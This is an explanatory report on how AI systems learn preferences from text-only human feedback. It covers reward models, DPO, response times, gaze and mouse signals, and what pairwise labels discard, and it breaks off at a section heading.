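# Preference signals lost when AI systems learn values from text alone

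## How AI systems learn from text feedback, and what it means for a signal to be lost

Companies that build chatbots teach them what people want largely by collecting people's judgements of written answers. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, scores an answer, or writes a short comment. The feedback is text-only when the company records nothing else about the person. It is fairly simple to collect, and it helped turn language models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that answer questions.

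The click also leaves out how strongly the person preferred the answer they chose, and whether they hesitated, skipped half the text, winced at a phrase, or expected a courtesy that neither answer included. Researchers can measure many such reactions with clocks, eye trackers, skin sensors, cameras and electrodes. Whether those measurements reveal anything about preferences that the click does not is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

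### From two answers to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error towards a higher numerical reward. Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer is, so RLHF estimates the reward from people's choices between answers. The best-known recipe is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

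The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. They trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Each pair gives a pairwise label, a record of which of two outputs a person chose. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

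In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the language model close to its earlier version, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those that people had judged. The resulting model is called the policy. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT policy with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The contractors who supplied the labels agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

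Getting from clicks to scores takes an assumption about how choices arise. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 2 and 1 make the same prediction as scores of 12 and 11. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people made come out as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, this amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

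$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The only information about the person in the loss function is their choice. For the same two answers, training pushes the scores apart by the same amount whether the person chose after one second or after a minute of doubt.

The model represents preference strength, meaning how much better one option is for a person than another, as the gap between the options' scores. It infers that gap from how consistent the choices are. If 95 of 100 comparisons go one way, the gap settles near 3. If only 60 do, it settles near 0.4. But consistency is an imperfect measure of strength. A 60 to 40 split among a hundred people could mean that all of them are nearly indifferent, or that sixty care a great deal and forty care just as much in the other direction, and the labels would be identical. Most pairs in a dataset also get a handful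 of judgements at best, so the reward model has to estimate strength from other, similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple example: someone picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, and the two choices do not show which preference is stronger.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the model until its probabilities for the two answers, relative to those of a frozen starting copy, fit the clicks under the Bradley-Terry formula. It starts from the same list of chosen and rejected answers, so it also omits whatever the label omits.

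Current practice is more complicated than the 2022 recipe. Developers repeat the cycle many times, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also warns that pairwise comparison "may hide intensity of preference". Developers now combine preference training with other stages, including training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Language models also supply some of the judgements. Lambert reports that the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

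When a language model is the judge, there is no human reaction to record. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. On the pairs where people had a clear preference, a language model with the same stored facts predicted their choice 59.6% of the time. A reward model that the researchers trained on participants' judgements reached 72.8% on people who were not in its training data. So even a click with no explanation can carry information that an AI judge fails to get from the text.

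### Three meanings of "text only"

The phrase "text only" can mean that people compare written answers and not pictures or recordings. It can also mean that people respond only with a click, a score or typed words, or that the reward model receives only words as input. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues, for example, receives the prompt and the response.

Each of these can hold without the others. Users of the image generator Midjourney click on one of several pictures, and Lambert notes that companies of this kind train on those choices. The judgement is a click, but the thing judged and the reward model's input are both pictures. If a volunteer instead read two written answers while wearing a pulse sensor, and the developer fed the pulse into the reward model, only the thing judged would be text. If a telephone service played a spoken answer, took the caller's tone of voice as the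 verdict, and gave the reward model a plain transcript of the answer, only the reward model's input would be text.

In this report, text-only feedback means that people judge written outputs by clicking, scoring or typing. The definition does not cover how developers then use those judgements. The distinction between collecting feedback and using it matters for any remedy, because a company could collect sensor data from its annotators and still train a reward model on words alone.

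A reward model has to score millions of new answers with no person present, so it usually can't rely on a measured pulse or gaze as input. Such signals can still be useful. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) predict how a reader's eyes would move over each answer and give the reward model those predictions along with the words. Kaufmann and colleagues instead use a signal such as response time, the time between seeing the options and giving a judgement, only during training, to sort comparisons from strong to weak. The finished reward model scores answers without it.

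### Where a signal drops out

Some preferences never reach the training data because nobody asks about them. Annotation forms often ask people to choose between two responses without letting them reject both. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that human preference datasets seldom let people say they are indifferent, since a tie seems to convey nothing useful about the two responses. Some of the pairs shown to annotators for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from feedback, differed only in punctuation, and the instructions told annotators to mark one as slightly better.

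Sometimes the person asked to choose between answers is not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts, most of which came from customers, and could only infer what the customers had wanted. The researchers never collected the customers' own preferences between the answers.

Annotators also react in ways that nobody records. They may pause before clicking, reread a paragraph or frown. These are implicit signals, which are reactions that people don't intend as feedback. A web page can easily time a pause, but recording a frown requires a camera and the annotator's consent. Asking people afterwards is only a partial substitute, because a self-report (what people say about their own preference, confidence or feeling) can cover only what they noticed and are willing to tell.

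The third kind of loss happens after the data are collected, when detail is discarded before training, much as a certificate might record only "pass" for an examination marked out of a hundred. This loss is the easiest to document in AI because developers describe it in their own reports. Annotators often answer on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better", but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce those answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In *AlpacaFarm*, about 18% of the choices were "slightly better", and the experiments treated them the same as the rest.

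Disagreement between people can be lost in the same way. For each item in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people chose one of six levels of preference and gave their reason in one or two sentences. The dataset's makers kept the three judgements that agreed most and removed items on which even those three were far apart. They took wide disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. Both explanations are plausible, but the filter also removes items on which people want different things.

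Meta, the company behind the Llama models, tried using strength and then gave it up. For *Llama 2* (2023) its researchers added a margin $m$ to the loss, larger when the annotator had marked a stronger preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is about 0.3, so training has little left to correct. With a margin of 3, the loss is about 2.1, and training pushes the scores much further apart. Meta found that the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs in which one answer was clearly better, but also drove scores towards two extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew, and that it filtered out pairs with similar responses.

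So developers do not always discard preference strength through carelessness. In Meta's case, strength ratings may have been redundant because the reward model could infer how much better one answer was from a large enough number of comparisons. Or the measure of success may have been too coarse, since testing whether a model predicts the winning answer hardly shows whether it has become better at estimating the margin. The published reports do not settle which explanation is right.

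Affective computing, which builds systems that detect, interpret or express emotion, has spent three decades recording what a click misses. The field takes its name from a 1995 paper and a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it draws on psychology and cognitive science as much as on computer science. It developed largely separately from preference learning, probably for both intellectual and practical reasons. In Lambert's history, preference learning descends from the economics of utility and from control engineering, where a goal is one number to maximise. Affective computing set out to identify states such as frustration or interest, which are not rankings of two outputs. On the practical side, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list the cost and precision of eye trackers and privacy concerns among the reasons gaze data are scarce in language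 research. In 2024 they knew of no earlier work that had put eye tracking or any other implicit feedback into a reward model.

### When a signal adds something

A recorded reaction is informative only if it adds something to the data a developer already has. Someone who smiles at answer A and then clicks on A has given two signs of the same preference. The smile may predict the click very well, but a developer who already has the click learns nothing more from it. Similarly, a long reading time may reflect only the length of the answer, which the developer can measure from the text.

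This suggests a strict test: a signal adds something only if it improves the prediction of a person's preference for someone who already has the text and the label. Write $T$ for the text, $L$ for the label, $S$ for the signal and $P$ for the preference. The quantity to measure is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(P; S \mid T, L) = H(P \mid T, L) - H(P \mid T, L, S).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability $p$, it equals $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the preference before the signal arrives, minus the uncertainty afterwards. If the difference is zero, the signal was redundant or irrelevant.

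Suppose 200 people compare the same two answers and all click on A, 100 of them quickly and 100 after hesitating. When they face the same choice a week later, 95 of those who clicked quickly choose A again, compared with 60 of those who hesitated.

| Invented example | Choose A again | Uncertainty about the retest |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, hesitation unknown | 77.5% | 0.77 bits |
| The 100 who were quick | 95% | 0.29 bits |
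| The 100 who hesitated | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| Average once hesitation is known | 77.5% | 0.63 bits |

Hesitation provides 0.14 bits of information per person here. That information could not have come from the text or the label, because both were the same for everyone.

Information about hesitation changes the odds, though the best guess is still A in both groups. In Bradley-Terry scores, the gap is about 2.9 for the quick group and 0.4 for the hesitant group, while the click alone gives 1.2 for both. A developer who counted only correct guesses might conclude that the information was worthless, because the score would be 77.5% with or without it. But the size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between an action that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. If people only slightly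 prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, the risky action is a poor choice.

The gain can be much smaller in real data. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 marked "slightly better" (58.6%). By the same arithmetic, knowing the strength rating adds about 0.02 bits, a seventh of the gain in the invented example. With so few pairs, a difference this large between the two rates would appear by chance about one time in six. The rating was also a self-report, so it is not direct evidence about pauses or pulses. The researchers nonetheless judged the "slightly better" answers too inconsistent to use, and built and tested their reward model on the "much better" ones alone.

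The test's result depends heavily on how $P$ is measured. If $P$ is defined as the label itself, every signal fails, because no uncertainty about $P$ remains once the label is given. The test needs a separate measure of preference, such as a repeated choice, a choice with money at stake, or what the person later does with the answer. All of these are open to dispute, since economists and philosophers have long disagreed over whether choices or statements better reveal what people prefer.

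*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, shows how much the result of such a calculation can depend on what is being predicted. Using data from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it first estimated how many bits of information about the annotators' majority verdict a score and a written comment add to one annotator's choice between two answers. The choice already carried most of the information, and the score and comment added only a modest amount. But the majority verdict is itself an aggregate of such choices, so the calculation could not reveal anything that choices systematically miss. The survey then changed the target to how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The written reasons added about 0.89 bits beyond the direction of the choice, and this gain vanished when the reasons were shuffled at random among annotators.

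This kind of shuffling is a useful safeguard because nobody can compute the conditional mutual information exactly for real language. Researchers estimate it by training one predictor with the signal and one without, then comparing them on cases neither has seen. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the predictors, since a weak one may miss information in the signal or may predict better with a signal that only restates the text.

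The gaze study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues repackaged information already in the text. Its gaze features improved the accuracy of reward models by more than 10% on existing preference datasets, but they came from a program that predicts eye movements from the text, and no annotator's eyes were tracked. Anything computed from $T$ alone has a conditional mutual information of exactly zero, though it may help a model that makes poor use of the text. The gain is real and may well be worth having, but showing that a reader's reaction contains information missing from the text and the click would require recording the reader.

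## Hesitation and the strength of a preference

A pause is the easiest reaction to record because it takes no extra work from the annotator. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people choose faster between options they value very differently than between options they value about equally. If annotators behave the same way, response times could indicate how strong a preference is, which a pairwise label omits. But people also slow down for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preference.

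### Why an answer may be slow

Preference strength, the gap in value between two options, is easily confused with confidence, which is how sure a person is that they picked the better one. Someone comparing two copies of a letter, one with a spelling mistake, will be certain which is better but may hardly care. Someone comparing two answers about a drug dose may care a great deal without knowing which is safe.

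Indifference means the gap in preference between the options is about zero. An indifferent person who has to choose may hesitate because neither option seems better, or may click at once to get it over with. Task difficulty is the work of reading and judging the options. Two long mathematical proofs take minutes to compare, even if one turns out to be plainly wrong.

A slow click could come from a weak preference, doubt about something important, indifference or a long text, and a fast one from a strong preference or carelessness.

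The strength of a preference matters most when an action might go badly wrong. Suppose a coding assistant can either rewrite a user's file at once or ask first. Rewriting goes well 95% of the time and destroys the user's work the other 5%. Suppose also that being asked has a value of 0 to the user and losing the work has a value of −20. If the user values a good rewrite at 0.5, rewriting at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 20, or about −0.5, so the assistant should ask. If the user values it at 3, the expected value is about +1.9, so the assistant should rewrite without asking. Both users prefer a good rewrite to a question and a question to a ruined file, so their error-free pairwise labels would be identical.

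The strength of a preference can also help when nothing is at risk. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that they prefer B to C without asking them to compare the two.

### The drift-diffusion model

Most attempts to estimate the strength of a preference from response time use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 in a theory of memory retrieval. Researchers have since applied it to choices between foods, sums of money and advertisements. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought a simple version of it into machine learning.

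The model divides a response into two parts. The person first takes in the options, which uses up the non-decision time. Then they weigh the options, and evidence builds up from zero. After a time $t$ of weighing, the evidence is

$$E(t) = vt + B(t).$$

The drift $v$ is the value of option A minus the value of option B, so it is positive for someone who prefers A. $B(t)$ is Brownian motion, a random process whose variance grows in proportion to time. The person picks A if the evidence reaches the upper barrier $a$ first, and B if it reaches the lower barrier $-a$ first. The time this takes is the decision time. The barrier height $a$ represents caution, because a careful person needs more evidence before choosing.

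Two formulas follow from these assumptions:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

If $v$ is zero, both options are equally likely to be chosen and the expected decision time is $a^2$, the longest possible for that level of caution. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2av$, so a developer who ignores decision times gets the standard reward model.

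Now code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then $P(A) - P(B)$, which equals $\tanh(av)$. Dividing it by the average time leaves

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time}]}.$$

In words, people who choose both consistently and quickly have a strong preference. With the barrier at $a = 1$, the formulas give these values:

| Strength $v$ | Picks the preferred option | Average choice | Average decision time |
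|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the strength of a preference rises from 2 to 4, the share of choices for the preferred option grows by less than two percentage points, but decision time falls by almost half. Twenty comparisons would all go the same way about 70% of the time at a strength of 2 and 99% of the time at a strength of 4, so you usually couldn't distinguish the two strengths from twenty choices alone. Choices are more useful when preferences are weak. Between strengths of 0.5 and 1, the share rises by 15 points, while decision time falls by only a sixth.

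These are averages, and single decision times vary widely. In the same model, the standard deviation is about 0.32 at a strength of 2 and 0.12 at a strength of 4, so one quick response is weak evidence of how strong a preference is.

Response times also depend on caution. A person with strength $v = 2$ and caution $a = 2$ makes the same choices as a person with $v = 4$ and $a = 1$, but takes 1.00 time units on average instead of 0.25. A developer who assumed that both were equally cautious would infer from the times that the second person's preference was four times as strong as the first's, when it is only twice as strong. In principle, choices and times together can separate strength from caution, because choices give the product $av$ and the ratio gives $v/a$. But measuring the product requires choices that vary, and people with strong preferences almost always choose the same way.

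The model also holds the amount of noise constant. Evidence is noisier when a pair of answers is harder to judge, so a large difference in value can produce the same slow and inconsistent choices as a small one. The drift therefore reflects both preference strength and task difficulty.

Reading time is probably the largest obstacle to inferring the strength of a preference from response times when the answers are written. Li and colleagues assume that each person's non-decision time is constant and known. This is reasonable for two pictures of snacks, but Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. If reading takes a minute and deciding takes a second, a small error in the estimated reading time can exceed the decision time, which is the part that reflects preference.

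People also do not always fit the basic model's prediction that errors and correct answers take equally long on average. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) reports that people's errors on difficult tasks are often faster than their correct answers. Psychologists therefore extended the model by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of at zero.

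### Tests with simulated times

Li and colleagues studied how a system can find a person's favourite option in a limited time by choosing which questions to ask. In their example, customers of an online shop skip nearly every product. Every skip is the same choice, but a customer who skips instantly probably dislikes the product more than one who hesitates.

In this analysis, when a system learns from choices alone, each question's weight is proportional to the variance of its answer, so choices reveal less as preferences get stronger. With $a = 1$, that variance falls from 0.071 at a preference strength of 2 to 0.0013 at a strength of 4, a factor of more than fifty. When the system also learns from decision times, each question's weight is at least the shortest average decision time among the questions asked, which only halves over the same range. A system without times could ask mainly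 about close calls, where choices vary more, but people take longest over those, and the system does not know in advance which pairs are close.

To test the method, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate new choices and times. The system that used response times identified the best option more reliably than systems that used choices alone. It did about as well when it had only the total response time, without knowing the non-decision time. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the result does not show that the method works on people who depart from it.

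Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to data that a developer has already collected, and to reward models built from neural networks. For linear reward functions, they proved that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the estimate uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. Their method needs an estimate of how long people take on average over each pair, but they designed the loss function so that small mistakes in that estimate have almost no effect on the learned rewards.

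All of their experiments used simulated response times. One used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of real people's preferences between AI-generated pictures. The researchers replaced those people with PickScore, a program that scores pictures, and used a drift-diffusion model to generate both choices and response times from the scores. The new method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone, but the researchers had assumed the link between response time and strength of preference, which a test on people would have to establish.

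In a simulation by Kaufmann and colleagues, treating response times as a direct measure of preference strength made predictions worse when annotators worked at different speeds. They generated sets of 50 comparisons with a drift-diffusion model and divided each set into five groups, each with its own speed, to represent faster and slower annotators. A model trained on choices alone correctly predicted 76.3% of new choices. A model that took the times as a direct measure of strength predicted 71.4%, because it treated slow annotators' choices as weak preferences.

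The paper's own method, ResponseRank, reached 77.7%. It compares response times only within a group and uses only their order, not how many seconds separate them. If an annotator answered one comparison faster than another, training pushes the reward model to score the two answers further apart in the faster comparison.

### Tests with recorded times

Real response times have improved predictions of simple choices in experiments. Echenique and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose between a small sum of money now and a larger one later. For each participant, they fitted a model to 100 choices and their response times, then predicted 40 other choices. The average error was 6%, lower than for a model fitted to choices alone. The model also predicted response times, and 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. That high share suggests that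 the model overestimated the variation in people's response times.

Response times may also help when a dataset mixes people with different preferences. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A with a strength of 1, one third prefer B with a strength of 3, and all are equally cautious, with $a = 1$. About 59% of the clicks go to A, so a standard reward model favours A. But the average strength favours B, at (2 × 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33. The supporters of B decide more than twice as fast, taking 0.33 time units on average, compared with 0.76 for the supporters of A.

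Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times make it possible to recover annotators' average preference, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. This is impossible from choices alone, however many there are. The proof assumes that all annotators are equally cautious, meaning that they need the same amount of evidence before choosing. The method estimates that amount from how rare very quick responses are, because gathering more evidence takes longer.

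The researchers tested the method on the same money experiment, with 98 people and 13,793 choices. As a target, they estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results. They then removed the names and tried to recover the average from up to 5,000 pooled responses. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences weigh money and delay in the same proportion. Choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, and adding response times raised the score only slightly, to about 0.998. The researchers acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators, in which case the method could give impatient people more influence than people who care more.

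*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), examines whether a reward model can adapt to a new person without retraining. The model receives a few of that person's past choices as examples and predicts the next one. The researchers proved that a simplified one-layer network given only choices will keep making errors about some new people, even with unlimited examples. Giving the network response times as well removes this problem.

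The paper calls adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", which is a stronger claim than its proof supports. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences from enough of their choices. The limitation comes from the paper's simplified network, which has to use the same linear formula to decode every new person's preferences.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with both simulated and recorded times. In the simulation, which used GPT-2, a small, older language model, times raised accuracy on newcomers from 69.4% to 87.5%. The recorded times came from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. Times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from each newcomer, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. Both gains were less than half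 as large as the one in the simulation. The model also had each participant's ratings of the foods, which a developer would rarely have for chatbot answers.

### Response times on written answers

In all of these favourable results, people chose between foods or sums of money, which they could take in at a glance. Kaufmann and colleagues tested recorded decision times on written answers and found no benefit.

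The researchers used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Four people, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The dataset also records how long they took. To imitate ordinary data collection, the researchers trained each reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. They then used ResponseRank to add information about preference strength from various sources.

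They measured performance on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that tests reward models on such matters as safety, mathematics and keeping to the question. The scores are averages over 30 training runs:

| Information used in training | RewardBench 2 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
| Choices and random rankings of strength | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
| Choices and response times | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
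| Choices and stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Choices and agreement between annotators | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

Rankings based on response times did no better than random rankings, which alone lowered the score by about five points. The low score therefore does not mean that fast annotators had weak preferences.

The comparison with random rankings also prevented a false positive. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, the model with response times predicted 72.4% of the majority choices, compared with 70.9% for choices alone and 72.2% for the model with random rankings. The extra ranking task seems to have reduced overfitting whatever the rankings contained.

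Stated strength improved the benchmark score by 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.414). Agreement between annotators improved it by 3.0 points, which is the best evidence in this experiment that information about strength can help a language reward model. With agreement data, the model also matched the choices-only score using about 30% fewer pairs.

But measuring agreement requires four judgements of every pair, so even with 30% fewer pairs, a developer would need almost three times as many judgements. Agreement also differs from the strength of an individual's preference, since people who feel strongly can still disagree.

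Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were unreliable because they covered the whole annotation form, on which annotators also rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their choice. This is plausible. Someone with a strong opinion might even spend longer on the form because they have more to write, which would reverse the expected link between fast choices and strong preferences.

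Their analysis suggests that reading was at least part of the problem. Within each annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, the stand-in for preference strength. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05, so length explained part of this already weak relationship. Comparing times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length made hardly any difference to the reward model.

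Carelessness may have contributed too. When the researchers compared response times across all annotators without grouping, the model did worse than random on the held-out MultiPref pairs. They suggest that some annotators were consistently fast and gave poor judgements, which the method treated as strong preferences. Li and colleagues had warned that response times might be unreliable in crowdsourcing because people's attention varies.

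The contaminated timer may therefore explain why response time correlates so weakly with agreement in this dataset, but a better timer might still fail. A shorter form would remove the time spent on other questions but not the time spent reading. Agreement is also an imperfect stand-in for the strength of a preference, so the low correlation may understate how closely response time tracks the strength of each person's own preference. A fairer test would record the click before asking anything else and separate reading time from deciding time. Suitable data are scarce, as Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times.

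### Looking back and forth

An eye tracker can show some of what happens during a pause. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 30 people as each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. Participants saw a written prompt and both images at once, chose an image with no time limit, and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Each comparison took 11 seconds on average.

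In the last second before a choice, people's eyes moved towards the image they were about to pick. By the key press, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Gaze measurements that excluded the last place a person looked still predicted the choice with 68% accuracy, but that prediction is redundant once the choice is known. The eye movement towards the chosen image also did not differ reliably between confident and unconfident choices.

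The number of times people switched their gaze between the two images predicted their confidence better than response time did. The researchers tried to distinguish high-confidence choices from the rest, using 1,740 comparisons by 29 people, after excluding one participant who had reported high confidence 59 times out of 60. Always guessing the more common category would have been right 55.0% of the time. Response time raised accuracy to 58.1%, and the number of switches raised it to 66.1%. A model with all 23 gaze measurements reached only 62.4%, probably because most of them mainly reflected how long the person took.

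People who take longer have more time to switch, so the researchers also compared switches per second. The rate was 0.38 when confidence was low, 0.34 when it was medium and 0.31 when it was high. Unsure participants not only looked for longer but also switched more often per second. Counting switches can therefore help to distinguish doubt from slowness, which response time alone cannot do.

The advantage of switches over response time may be smaller than the accuracies suggest. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on where one draws the line between confident and unsure, was 0.70 for switches and 0.66 for response time, where 0.5 is chance. The study also measured confidence, not preference strength. Someone may switch repeatedly because two images are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to spot. People comparing two long written answers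 would have another reason to switch, since readers often go back to check a detail.

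## What people read, skip and revisit

Eye and mouse movements can show which parts of an answer someone read, skipped or went back to. A pairwise label is the same whether the person read both answers to the end or stopped reading one after a line. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict people's preferences from how they read.

These recordings measure attention, meaning which part of the text a person is taking in at a given moment, not whether they think the text is good. Someone may linger on a sentence because it interests them, confuses them or contains a figure they suspect is wrong, and the recording may look the same in all three cases. Skipping is ambiguous too, since people skip what they already know as well as what bores them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that switching gaze more often between a pair of images was a sign of low confidence, not of liking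 either image. A developer who treats attention as approval risks training a system to hold people's attention instead of helping them.

### Recording where someone looks

A reader's eyes pause on a word (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade), taking in no new information during the jump. A word's total reading time is the combined duration of all fixations on it, including those after the reader comes back. If someone looks at a word for 0.3 seconds, moves on and later returns for 0.2 seconds, its first fixation duration is 0.3 seconds and its total reading time is 0.5 seconds.

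Laboratory eye trackers measure this with dedicated cameras. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a tracker that recorded gaze 60 times a second and software that matched each fixation to the nearest word. The recorded position can still drift up or down by a line, so the researchers had to correct cases where a reader seemed to jump to another line and to the right but had probably just moved along the same line.

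Webcam tracking is cheaper and less precise. The person calibrates a program such as WebGazer at the start of a session, and it then estimates from the camera image where on the screen they are looking. It runs on an ordinary home computer, but it has to work with different cameras and screens, and with people who move their heads.

### Mouse and gaze in conversations with chatbots

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse and webcam data while people questioned chatbots. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chose a topic, such as the title of a Wikipedia article they had heard of but did not know well, then asked at least three questions about it over at least 90 seconds. In one version, two language models answered side by side, and the worker marked the better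 answer. In the other, one model answered, and the worker compared each answer with the one before. The website recorded pointer and gaze positions about ten times a second.

The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 records, 695 of them pairwise, from 59 workers. The researchers removed another 24 workers, mainly because their summaries of the conversations were weak.

Some people read steadily to the end, some turned back partway and some barely read the answer. On average, they read the left answer faster than the right one and spent more of their time on the beginning of long answers. The pointer's position was closely related to where people were looking in long answers, because they had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll, but only weakly related in short answers, which needed no scrolling.

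The researchers turned each recording into features, such as how long the person looked at each answer and the furthest character they reached. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on these features and basic facts about the text, such as its length. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four.

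For comparison, the researchers trained language models to predict the preferred answer from the text alone. These models chose correctly about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not trained on these data, reached 53%. The researchers suggest that the preferences were hard to predict because the answers came from capable models and rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice.

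They then tested whether the predicted preferences could improve other language models. They used DPO to train eight small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the preferences that each reward model predicted for held-out pairs. GPT-4.1 mini scored the small models' answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10, before and after this training:

| Source of preferences | Accuracy on pairs | Gain in score after DPO |
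|---|---|---|
| Workers' own labels | – | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text, gaze and mouse | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Random forest, mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |

ModernBERT is a small language model. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage of mouse data without gaze data is too large for the choice of test questions alone to explain.

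The paper's abstract combines the best results of two different reward models. The 64% accuracy came from the forest with both gaze and mouse data, while the nearly threefold improvement after DPO, from 0.12 to 0.35, came from the forest without gaze. When the researchers added gaze, accuracy rose by 1.5 points but the gain after DPO fell by almost half. They suspect that the model with gaze had fitted noise in the webcam data. That is plausible, but if a more accurate reward model can produce a worse language model, accuracy on these 695 pairs is a poor guide to how useful the predictions are.

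### Problems with the 64% result

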